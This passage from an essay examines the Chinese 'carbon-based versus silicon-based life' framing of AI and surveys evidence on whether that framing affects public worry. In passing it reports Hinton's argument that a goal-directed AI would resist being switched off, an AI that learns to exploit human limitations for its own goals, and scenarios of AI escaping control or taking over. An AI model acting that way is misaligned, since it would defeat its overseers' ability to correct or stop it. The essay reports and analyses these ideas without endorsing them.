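Mi Lei, who chaired it, argued for merger. He said the evolution of carbon-based life may have reached a bottleneck, and that humans are too limited to face a complex world alone. In his view, the next step would be "carbon-based plus silicon-based plus technology", and beings that combine the two would be the descendants of human civilisation. Because speech is so slow, he imagined linking brains by optical fibre and connecting the resulting "brain network" (脑联网) to AI computing centres. He added that the Sun may destroy the solar system in a few billion years, and that humanity must be able to leave by then. That may be a reason to develop technology,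 but it doesn't justify merging with AI this century. Mi is the founding partner of 中科创星, which invests in and incubates advanced technology companies, so he has a financial interest in this kind of future.

Liu Cixin was not persuaded. He said the idea of merger may be a comfort people give themselves, and asked what difference a small human part would make once AI had left humans far behind. He was also sceptical about the engineering. Current brain implants recognise patterns in brain signals and turn them into commands for movement, whereas sending memories or thoughts from one brain to another would require an understanding of the brain that scientists don't have. Mi answered that implants already help people control movement and speech, and let some blind people see something. Liu's objection still holds, since none of those implants transfers memories.

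Liu's main argument is strong if the purpose of merging is to keep up with AI. A faster connection would not make the brain itself think faster, and a slow part can hold back a fast system. Defenders of merger could reply that the human part would supply the goals, just as a driver adds nothing to a car's power but decides where it goes. They would then face the alignment problem, because they would have to explain why a far stronger AI would keep taking its goals from the weaker part.

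Liu did describe one way for humanity to continue in silicon, though only as a plot idea. In his story *The Wandering Earth*, people escape a dying Sun by moving the planet. He said that if he rewrote it today, they could upload themselves to a server, and all of humanity could fit into a small machine. Uploading would require even fuller knowledge of the brain than the brain-to-brain links he considered so hard to achieve. It would also be a strange kind of coexistence, because no carbon-based humans would be left.

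Zhang Shuangnan, an astrophysicist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, doubted that AI would replace or threaten people. He said that machines made up for weak muscles and vehicles for slow legs, and that AI now makes up for limits of memory and intelligence. He uses AI every day and feels that he is evolving with it. He has built a teaching assistant with OpenClaw, a popular agent program that Chinese users call "the lobster" (龙虾). He said humans would keep a niche in curiosity, imagination and creativity.

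Zhou Hongyi asked Zhang whether AI was cleverer than him. Zhang said it was much more stupid, at least in his own field, where he could judge its answers. Zhou told him he must be using it wrongly. But Zhang also raised a problem for his own optimism. Experts learn their judgement by doing basic work as beginners, and he asked where the next experts will come from if AI does that work. Without that judgement, people won't be able to tell when AI is wrong.

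Zhou, whose company sells AI security, agreed that AI could be an excellent assistant but expected it to divide humanity. People who can build and manage AI would stay in control, while those who can't might come to depend on it. His own experience suggests that even the first group may struggle, because the several programming agents he managed wrote code faster than he could read it. He expected people to hand over some of the coding at first and eventually all of it, and to lose the ability to do it themselves.

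At the end, Mi asked each speaker to name the most science-fictional thing that could happen. Zhou imagined ten billion agents, a new species with its own identities and society, finally living in peace with humans. Zhang imagined a party with aliens. Zhou was describing a future he would like to see, and he gave no reason to think it likely.

### What people would still do

Four months later, the business news outlet 第一财经 (Yicai) asked a panel at the World AI Conference about niches. The title was about how carbon and silicon could go forward together, "from coexistence to co-evolution".

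Du Lan, of the World Digital Science Academy, said that one day in AI is like a year among humans. AI changes daily, she said, while industries plan by the quarter and companies reorganise by the year. She cited an MIT report that 95 per cent of companies could not yet see a significant benefit from AI in their accounts, although a few had recovered their costs in just over five months. She saw the task as adapting. Chen Tianrun, whose company 魔芯科技 trains AI to understand three-dimensional space, thought the rise of agents was as hard to stop as the shift from petrol to electric cars. For both, living with silicon mostly meant adopting AI quickly enough.

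The moderator then asked what advantage humans would keep. Du said communication, love and genuine feeling. Chen said empathy, warmth and smell, which AI cannot manage yet, and the roboticist Qi Peng said the exchange of thoughts and emotions. An advantage that depends on what AI can't do lasts only until someone builds an AI that can. Zhao Hongyi of 宇泛智能 gave a more durable answer, that humans can bear responsibility. A court can hold a surgeon or a company liable however capable the machine is, unless people change the law.

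Zhao's warning against treating AI as a person too early fits with this. He thought people panic because they feel AI is beyond their control. Treating it as a person could also make it easier for a manufacturer to blame the machine for harm the manufacturer caused. But at the same event, his company's four-legged robot, 灵猫 ("spirit cat"), performed double backflips, and the report presents it as a silicon-based "life form" with a physical body. Yicai organised the event and lists "advertisement" (广告) among the article's keywords, so the piece is better evidence of how companies want people to see AI than of what experts think.

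### A silicon-based member of the family

Li Xiang, the founder of the electric-car maker Li Auto, has made coexistence a product plan. Wallstreetcn's *Li Xiang talks about "Li Auto's" latest strategy* (2024) summarises an interview in which he describes three stages of AI. In the first, AI assists people, who remain responsible, as with a car that still needs a driver. In the second, agents complete difficult tasks by themselves. In the third, AI becomes a member of the family and even the main organiser of the household, and preserves the family's memories.

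This last stage is called 硅基家人, a term that also appears in Wallstreetcn's Chinese headline. The English version has "silicon-based family", but 家人 here means a family member. Li calls it his company's ultimate goal. He said that nearly half of Li Auto's research spending went on AI and that a base of a million households would help the company spread its assistant from the car to the home and to smart glasses. *Li Xiang Talks AI, A Chasm Behind Him?*, on the trade news site Gasgoo, describes a company under pressure to catch up in AI and says there is an air of "self-justification" in how its founder talks about the technology.

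A company would design this "family member", and presumably charge for it and be able to withdraw it, even though the phrase suggests loyalty. A household that let the AI manage everything and store the family's memories would find it hard to give up. This is a household version of Liu's warning about handing over functions that people later can't take back, and it could happen even if the AI wanted nothing.

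### Coexistence as something to work for

Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, also hopes for coexistence but does not treat it as the natural result of progress. Zeng's slides, *From Safety Redlines to Live in Harmony with AGI*, call for moving from preventing risks to "optimizing symbiosis". AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. The slides also consider an AI that evolves by itself and learns to use human limitations to reach its own goals.

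Zeng explained why safety should come first in an interview with a *People's Daily* commentator, which appeared in English as China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026). The headline was "Better slow than sorry". His version of coexistence is less comforting than Guo's because it depends on people solving the safety problems in time, with no assurance that they will. It is also easier to defend, since it doesn't require AI to be alive or to share anything with humans.

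## Does this way of talking make people more or less worried about AI?

The carbon-silicon framing could just as plausibly lower worry about AI as raise it. The effect is hard to determine partly because worry involves separate beliefs about whether an AI takeover is likely, whether it would be bad, and whether anyone could prevent it. The same words can push these beliefs in different directions.

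### Why it might raise worry

Calling AI a form of life suggests motives that the word "software" does not, because living things try to stay alive, need resources and may compete for them. Hinton argued that an agent with a goal would resist anyone who tried to switch it off. Someone who hears "silicon-based life" can reach the same conclusion without his argument, because they already know that living things resist death. This inference is unreliable, since it would apply equally to a weather-forecasting program, which runs on silicon but has no motives.

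The framing also makes loss of control easier to picture, because it replaces an abstract idea, a system that people can no longer correct, with the familiar story of a stronger species pushing out a weaker one. People tend to judge an event more likely when they can easily imagine it. Zhou Hongyi's warnings are mostly about unpredictable agents, but his line about a silicon-based species is probably easier to remember than his company's test results.

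### Why it might lower worry

If silicon-based life replaces carbon-based life the way mammals replaced the dinosaurs, nobody is to blame and nobody can stop it. Someone who accepts this comparison may think AI is more likely to replace humans and still worry less about it, which is roughly what Sutton recommends. But the comparison leaves out that companies build AI on purpose and that governments can restrict those companies.

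The wording can also make a danger sound fictional, because many people first came across silicon-based life in stories. Promises of coexistence are more directly reassuring. Liu Cixin suspected that people comfort themselves with the idea of merging with AI, and calling AI a partner or a "family member" suggests that people should welcome it more than inspect it.

Debating the fate of carbon-based and silicon-based life may draw attention away from problems AI already causes, such as bad medical advice, leaked data and agents that delete the wrong files. If so, this way of talking could make people more worried about future systems and less worried about present ones.

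### What Chinese surveys measure

More than 85 per cent of Chinese respondents see AI as more beneficial than harmful, compared with less than 45 per cent in the United States. Asterisk's *China's Last Bus* takes these figures from Stanford University's 2026 AI Index Report. It warns, however, that outsiders may mistake fear for optimism in a country where people remember the mass layoffs of the 1990s. A worker who rushes to learn the latest AI tool may be excited about it, or afraid of losing a job to someone who learned it first.

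The Chinese figure is weak evidence against the idea that the carbon-silicon framing causes widespread alarm. The two countries differ in much more than vocabulary, and nobody knows how the Chinese respondents would have answered if the carbon-silicon terms were less common. The question was also about the balance of benefit and harm, and someone can expect AI to do more good than harm and still think there is a small chance of catastrophe.

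Survey questions about AI risk often leave out the chance of a takeover. *Beyond Risk Reduction*, a study of trust in AI in China, measures perceived risk by averaging eight items scored from 1 to 7, which it describes as covering job losses, privacy, biased algorithms and broader ethical problems. A person who feared an AI takeover but wasn't worried about privacy or jobs could get a low score. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 survey in which 48 per cent of American adults agreed that AI was a likely cause of human extinction. A comparable figure from a representative Chinese survey in 2025 or 2026 is hard to find.

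### Describing AI as a being

Pauketat and colleagues also ran four experiments, with 2,702 American participants in total, on how reading about an AI with a mind of its own affects people. They invented an assistant called Corion. In one version, Corion notices a cool breeze, switches itself on and decides to read about wind instead of doing calculations. In the other, it stays off until somebody needs a calculation.

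In the first experiment, with 254 people, reading about the independent Corion raised ratings of how harmful AI is in general by about half a point on a seven-point scale, but did not detectably change support for banning advanced AI. A second experiment, with 256 people, instead described Corion as having feelings, such as enjoying the breeze. Perceived harm rose by a similar amount, and support for bans rose by about 0.6 points. Across all four experiments, however, giving Corion feelings had inconsistent effects on perceived threat and policy views. Making it independent raised perceived threat but had no effect on support for bans.

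This is the best support for the idea that giving AI interests of its own makes people more worried. The phrase "silicon-based life" probably suggests both independence and feelings. In one of the pilot studies, 100 people ranked the capacities they associated with sentience, which included "life". But a two-word label is much weaker than seven explicit statements about what an assistant can do, so its effect is likely to be smaller. Greater worry may not lead people to want stricter rules.

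Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, came closer to testing wording alone. Between January and May 2026, they gave American participants seven or eight pages of articles about either language models or recommendation systems. They kept the facts the same but varied the wording, so some participants read that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while others read that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them".

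The human-like wording made little difference. The researchers excluded people who failed a reading test, leaving 815, including 97 who read different articles about catastrophic risks. For both technologies combined, the data favoured "no effect" on 12 of 13 measures, including whether humans might lose control of AI, and were inconclusive on the other. For language models alone, the result on loss of control was inconclusive.

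After reading the articles about catastrophe, people took a more negative view of AI's effect on society and had less confidence in safety testing. Hou and colleagues measured the strength of the evidence with Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. The data on AI's effect on society were about 147,000 times as likely if views had changed as if they hadn't. For confidence in safety testing, the factor was about 37. The study compared the same people before and after reading, so some may have given the answers that the articles obviously invited. Even so, the evidence for a change in views on loss of control was inconclusive.

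The claims in a text therefore seem to matter more than how human its verbs are. This suggests that "Silicon-based life will replace us" might well worry people because it makes a frightening claim, while "My silicon-based colleague never sleeps" probably has very little effect. People who had read the catastrophe articles also described a chatbot in more human terms afterwards, so worry may lead to lifelike language as well as result from it.

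Small overall effects could also result from two opposing effects that offset each other. In a regression analysis, *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026) found that people who saw a decision-support system as more human-like also saw more risk in it. But they trusted its competence more, and that trust was associated with seeing less risk. People who knew more about the subject saw more risk overall, and their trust depended less on how human-like the system seemed.

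### How far these results carry over

None of these studies tested the carbon-silicon wording, and it is unclear whether a Chinese-language experiment has. The most important difference is that human-like language makes AI seem similar to people, while the carbon-silicon wording describes AI as alive but made of something else. *From tools to thieves* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that people who described AI as a "friend", "teacher" or "assistant" tended to trust it more. This is a correlation, and people who already trust AI may prefer friendly metaphors. "Silicon-based life" lacks that warmth, so it may suggest a threat without encouraging the trust that would offset it.

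People fear AI with a familiar kind of mind, though a strange one may frighten them more. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), 59 per cent of the public agreed that AI with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than AI without it, and 14 per cent disagreed. Among AI researchers, 46 per cent agreed and 25 per cent disagreed. Both groups were judging a hypothetical machine, though, and people who joke about being carbon-based do not necessarily think their phones have experiences.

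Hou and colleagues also tested only a single reading session, whereas Chinese speakers meet 硅基 repeatedly, in company names as well as in predictions. The researchers acknowledge that effects might build up over longer exposure. Repetition could gradually make AI seem more alive, or people could get so used to 硅基生命 that they stop noticing the word "life" in it.

An experiment could settle much of this fairly cheaply. *Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?* (Zhang, 2026) describes a related experiment conducted in April 2026 with 635 Chinese adults from an online panel. It varied whether a risk was visible and who provided the information (such as scientists, governments or AI companies), and measured fear of AI. A similar study could give half its readers an article about 人工智能 (artificial intelligence) and the other half the same article with that term replaced by 硅基生命.

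### Science fiction and distraction

Chinese reactions to *AI 2027* show that calling a scenario fiction can be a way to dismiss it. In that scenario, published in April 2025, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors imagined AI overtaking humans within about two years and possibly wiping them out. *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report* analyses nine Chinese items about it, most from the first few days. On Zhihu, where the discussion had more than 155,000 views, some users called the scenario "semi-science fiction" and suspected it was meant to influence American policy. Another user took it more seriously because Kokotajlo's earlier predictions had done well.

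Calling something fiction can also make it easier to discuss. A post on the developer site Juejin titled "AI 2027: A Science Fiction Article" retold the scenario more faithfully than the other items did, including the theft of AI models and the question of Taiwan. The analysis suggests that the title made this possible. The post had only 24 views, so it can't have worried many people. The analysis covered only nine items about one foreign forecast, and it did not measure readers' fear or count metaphors. It shows that some Chinese readers use "science fiction" to dismiss a warning, but not that carbon-silicon wording makes them do so.

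The evidence on distraction is stronger, and it goes against the idea that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three survey experiments with 10,800 participants. People read headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, about its immediate effects on society or about its benefits. They were much more concerned about immediate risks than existential ones, and reading the catastrophic headlines did not distract them from present harms.

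This should carry over, at least roughly, to Chinese warnings that silicon-based life will replace humanity, since a headline about extinction is still a warning and may put people on their guard generally. It may apply less to cheerful discussions of how carbon and silicon can advance together, like the one Yicai organised. These are not warnings, and Hoes and Gilardi did not test whether that kind of talk distracts people.

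### Official warnings without carbon or silicon

In November 2026, the Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi* published one of the starkest official Chinese warnings about AI. *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance"), an essay under the name Qing Yuan, says frontier models "already show signs of escaping human constraints". It adds that during an intelligence explosion, AI could develop goals that differ from what humans expect, and might even threaten human survival. The journal's website repeated the warning on 27 November in an extract, *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* ("What practical challenges does global AI governance face?").

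Guo Yike has much the same fear about goals, but he expresses it through a theory of carbon-based and silicon-based life. The *Qiushi* essay uses neither 碳基 (carbon-based) nor 硅基 (silicon-based). It does borrow from biology when it describes advanced agents as showing continuous "self-evolution" (自我进化), and it refers to machines beginning to think. But it calls for people to keep AI "always under human control" (始终处于人类控制之下) and ends by comparing AI to a 千里马, a horse that can run a thousand *li* in a day, which people must learn to ride well. The comparison treats AI as a living thing that could hurt people, but not as one that will inherit their civilisation.

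Other official language is similar. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from MIRI, an American research institute that studies AI risk, reports that at the World AI Conference in July 2026 Xi Jinping called for measures to "forestall loss of control". *全球亟须加快完善人工智能治理体系* (2026), an overview by the state news agency Xinhua, reports Hinton's warning that humans must make sure AI does not turn on them. Its verb for "turn on" is 反噬, literally "to bite back", which again likens the danger to an animal attacking its owner. The overview does not mention carbon or silicon either.

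These texts are too few to show that officials never use the pair. State-run newspapers do print it, as 中国社会科学报 did when it interviewed Guo. But officials have an obvious reason to avoid it when they speak for themselves, because a government can more easily promise to control a tool than a new form of life. In *从技术变革到全球治理* ("From technological change to global governance"), an essay for a Beijing reading club, Zhou Li (2026) calls AI first of all an advanced tool that humans created. It is a guess that this choice of words is deliberate.

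Official worry also has limits. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) says that Beijing has dismissed some foreign warnings as "fearmongering" and sees calls to slow AI down as an attempt to hold China back. But it also notes that Beijing's own safety framework warns that AI may show a "self-accelerating" trend. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported in September that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the risks Anthropic's researchers were warning about.

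Observers disagree about how much the *Qiushi* essay changes. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) surveys reactions and cites the China specialist Matt Sheehan, who knows of no equally authoritative Chinese publication that has put existential risk so strongly. Other readers may think the journal was speaking only for itself and that policy has not changed, and the essay contains no call to slow down. Some Chinese readers also understand 智能爆发 as a looser "burst" of intelligence, not the runaway process that English speakers mean by "intelligence explosion". Even on the cautious reading, the essay shows that a Chinese text can express serious worry about AI without calling it a form of life.

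### Who gets to define the future

In the carbon-silicon story, evolution decides the future. The writer Afra Wang, who grew up in China and visited most of its major AI labs in the spring of 2026, gives a more political account in *Mandate of AI*. She argues that the industry and its richest leaders define the future in Silicon Valley, while in China the state does, with the industry as one of its instruments. Questions about AI and human meaning, or AI and jobs, are therefore left to the state and the academic institutions it funds, she says. When her group asked researchers about their ambitions, they kept hearing the same modest answer, "I want AI to replace myself." Here "replace" means taking over one person's work, not deciding the fate of humanity.

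*What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* argues that not everything comes from the top, since scientists and other intellectuals help shape Chinese policy and Beijing does not fully control companies. Lab leaders have become bolder since Wang's trip. She contrasted Silicon Valley's interest in AI that improves itself with a Chinese preference for AI that works in the physical world, but jacquesthibs reports that by November the Chinese company Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training".

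The people who use the carbon-silicon framing are also a partial exception to Wang's account. Zhou Hongyi, Mi Lei and Li Xiang are all businessmen, and they discuss the future of humanity in public without much modesty. One possible reason is that the framing is politically safe, since a forecast about carbon and silicon mentions no ministry or rival country. An article about *AI 2027* that ran on two mainstream Chinese sites fits this explanation. It kept the prediction that superintelligence would take over the world but removed every reference to China from the timeline.
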